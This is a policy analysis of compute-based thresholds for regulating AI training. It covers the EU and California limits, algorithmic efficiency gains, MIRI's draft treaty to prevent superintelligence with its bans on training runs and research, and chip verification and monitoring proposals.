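By the rule of thumb used earlier, DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, 3 percent below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of California's. Moonshot's Kimi K3 would cross the EU's threshold after training on 16 trillion tokens of text, about half of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, but it would need 160 trillion to cross California's. Kimi K3, one of the strongest models of 2026, therefore probably falls outside the American laws.

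Most complaints about the EU's computation threshold are that it is too low. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so more models cross a fixed threshold each year. France and Germany want a higher one, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but the Act gives no formula for doing so. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

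Better algorithms are a reason to lower a computation threshold, even as training runs grow. If the aim is to regulate only the few largest models, as Belfield (2024) assumes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, from 10²⁵ operations to 2.5 × 10²⁶ after two years. If the aim is to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, and the computation needed for that ability falls 2.5-fold a year, the threshold should drop to 1.6 × 10²⁴ over the same two years. These thresholds differ by a factor of more than 150, so no single number can serve both aims.

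### How fast a fixed threshold loosens

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four studies and estimates a 2.5-fold efficiency gain a year, with a plausible range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Half the weight goes to a study of the computation needed to run a model at a fixed score on hard science questions, and the rest to three studies of training, two of which give almost the same rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the method behind Epoch AI's index and find that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls about sixfold a year. Their range is 1 to 50, because the estimate depends heavily on which family of models they use to measure the value of extra computation.

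The table shows how much training computation would match a 10²⁵ run of today at three rates.

| Years from now | 1.5-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

At the middle rate, a developer could build the same model three years later with a sixteenth of the computation, far below the EU's threshold.

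Algorithmic progress may be slower for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains appear only at large scale. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, tiny by present standards, the gain over a decade may be only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. The gains are also uneven over time. Measured in logarithms, 72 percent of them at 2023 scale came from the move to the Transformer. A threshold that fell by the same percentage every year could therefore be too strict for several years and then suddenly too loose.

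### Drift without a cap, and with one

These rates describe ordinary progress, mostly by developers who could buy any chip they could afford, so they are not evidence that scarcity makes developers more efficient. A cap matters here only if it raises them. If a cap raised the rate from 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year, the capped developer would get 27 times as much from each calculation after three years instead of 16 times, a difference that ordinary progress makes up in about seven months. A regulator who picked the wrong ordinary rate would make a much larger error, because three years at 1.5-fold gives a 3-fold gain and three years at 6-fold gives a 216-fold one. That uncertainty is too large for anyone to detect a modest extra gain in existing data, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot shows a clear one.

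The incentive to be efficient depends on the kind of rule. The EU's threshold doesn't stop anyone from training a larger model, and Belfield expects complying with rules of this kind to be a small part of the cost of training, so a developer has little reason to redesign its algorithms to stay just under the threshold. A ban on training above a certain size would be a binding cap and would reward efficiency much more.

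But a ban could also slow ordinary progress, which has depended on fast growth in research. Tadepalli estimates that leading laboratories' staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, and that each doubling of the total research done made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If staff numbers stopped growing, each further doubling would take twice as long as the one before. Efficiency would then rise about sixfold in five years instead of a hundredfold. The sixfold figure assumes that researchers don't duplicate one another's work and that AI systems don't take over more of the research.

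### A treaty that also limits research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, argues that AI far more capable than people at every mental task would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by MIRI staff, proposes a treaty to prevent such AI. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto. The draft treaty counts computation in several ways.

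| What it counts | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a new training run | Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Operations in further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ | Ban |
| Operations in a new training run | 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Connected AI chips | More than 16 H100s' worth | Owner must declare them and accept monitoring |

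The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations would have stopped DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. A cluster of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is small enough to escape monitoring. It needs a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with it would be impractical. The chip limit counts memory as well as speed. If it counted only speed, an owner could connect 106 of Nvidia's slower, memory-rich H20s without declaring them, instead of 13.

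The treaty's limits, like any others, would become less restrictive as efficiency improves, by about a hundredfold in five years at a rate of 2.5-fold a year. A run of 10²² operations, which an undeclared cluster could finish in a week, would then produce a model as capable as one that needed a banned 10²⁴ run when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly gain, which would reach that point a little sooner. They add that the size of cluster inspectors have to watch would also shrink threefold a year. At that rate, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and eventually to home computers, which they think governments should not monitor even if they could.

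Scher and colleagues propose limiting research as well as computation. Article VIII of their draft agreement restricts work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on spreading training over many sites, and on making or designing better AI chips. Applications such as medical diagnosis stay legal. These restrictions limit the responses that a cap on chips might provoke, namely better use of each chip and better home-made chips. Scher and colleagues say a cap on computation is not enough by itself, because if only computation or only research were restricted, AI would go on improving through the other.

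To enforce the article, governments would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers. Approved training runs could use only methods on an official list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

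The weak point is that algorithmic research can be done with few chips. Researchers could have developed about half the innovations in Peter Barnett's catalogue on eight H100s, half the size of the largest cluster that could go undeclared. Inspectors at data centres would never see that work. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape notice, and rely on the law and whistleblowers. That would probably stop most of the research, since salaried staff do it and most of them want to keep their jobs and obey the law. But a treaty meant to last decades also has to work despite those who don't.

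A ban on publishing ideas also raises a free speech question. Scher and colleagues cite the American rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it. Courts have not settled whether that rule is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could decide. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and defend this ban only as necessary for their aim.

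### What a capped developer would improve next

A developer under a limit on training has reason to improve whatever the limit leaves out, as exporters did under steel quotas. The largest omission is the computation used to run a model. A model can do better without further training if it works longer on a problem, or tries many answers and picks the best.

Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut the computation a model needs per answer about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much computation to train it. The estimate implies that a developer limited to a tenth of the training computation it wanted could compensate by using 3 to 10 times as much on each answer. This would be expensive for a company with millions of users, but much less so for a government or laboratory with one important problem to solve, which is the kind of use that a rule about dangerous abilities most needs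 to catch.

Z.AI has already moved this way with GLM-5.4, whose looped layers add calculation whenever the model runs. Distillation is another route, because the computation used to train the stronger model does not necessarily count towards the copy's total. The New York bill's distillation clause would have covered some copies. The MIRI draft's limit on further training closes part of the gap for models that already exist.

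The MIRI draft has no cap on running models. Scher and colleagues reasoned in 2025 that existing models did not seem able to advance dangerous research much by running, and that monitoring what models do would be far more intrusive than monitoring training. The first reason is weaker now, since Tadepalli reports that AI companies say their own models speed up their research. Scher and colleagues also wrote that once models could do much to advance dangerous research, governments would have to control running as well as training.

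### Remedies and their problems

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023) would give an international agency that power, and the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days. The agency would need to know how fast efficiency is growing. If it lowered the limit 2.5-fold a year while efficiency grew sixfold, the limit would be 14 times too high after three years. The method of Ho and colleagues could help, because in simulations it detected a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in 38 percent of the simulations with no speed-up, so an agency could use it to start an inquiry but should not change a limit based on it alone. Each reduction would also bring more harmless projects under the rule, and developers planning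 a year-long project would not know which limit would apply at the end.

Regulators could test what models can do instead of using computation as a stand-in. Belfield objects that developers often discover an ability only after training or even releasing a model, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities but say nobody can predict them reliably. The usual compromise is to use a computation threshold to decide which models regulators test. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supports a version in which developers can argue that a model above the EU's threshold is not dangerous. That would spare harmless large models but would not catch dangerous models below the threshold. Testing a sample of smaller models, as the MIRI draft proposes for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, would address that problem better and show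 regulators how quickly models below the threshold were becoming more capable.

A limit on total computation would cover running models as well as training them, and would take computing power away from every harmless use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, counting better chips, more spending and better algorithms. If the stock of chips were frozen, only better algorithms would add to effective compute, at perhaps 2.5-fold a year, and that rate might not hold. Tadepalli models AI systems doing AI research with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers, and progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, and the model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, which would slow progress. The model does show that a cap on chips is safest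 before AI systems can do most of the research.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues for three overlapping controls: training thresholds, limits on who may run powerful models and at what scale, and identity checks on customers who rent computing power. A developer could get round one of these more easily than all three. The British think tank acknowledges that American and Chinese companies own most of the infrastructure, so the controls would last only as long as Washington or Beijing wants them.

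All of these limits depend on knowing where the chips are and what they are used for. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests, among other checks, having inspectors count chips and confirming each chip's location by how quickly it responds to distant servers. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorised places.

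Scher and Thiergart also suggest slowing the links between groups of chips, for example groups of 128, so that the groups can send out text but cannot exchange the data that training needs. DeepSeek's engineers spent years learning to train over slow links, and such a limit would encourage more work on that problem. The MIRI draft addresses this by restricting research on training across separate sites.

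Efficiency also makes chips harder to find, because each job needs fewer of them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 100 in five years. Meters built into the chips could report their use, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then the same model might need between a 150th and a 1,500th of today's computation. Scher and Thiergart reply that inspectors inside data centres can do much of the monitoring in the meantime, and that engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. That would save several years, provided inspectors had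 already found the chips.
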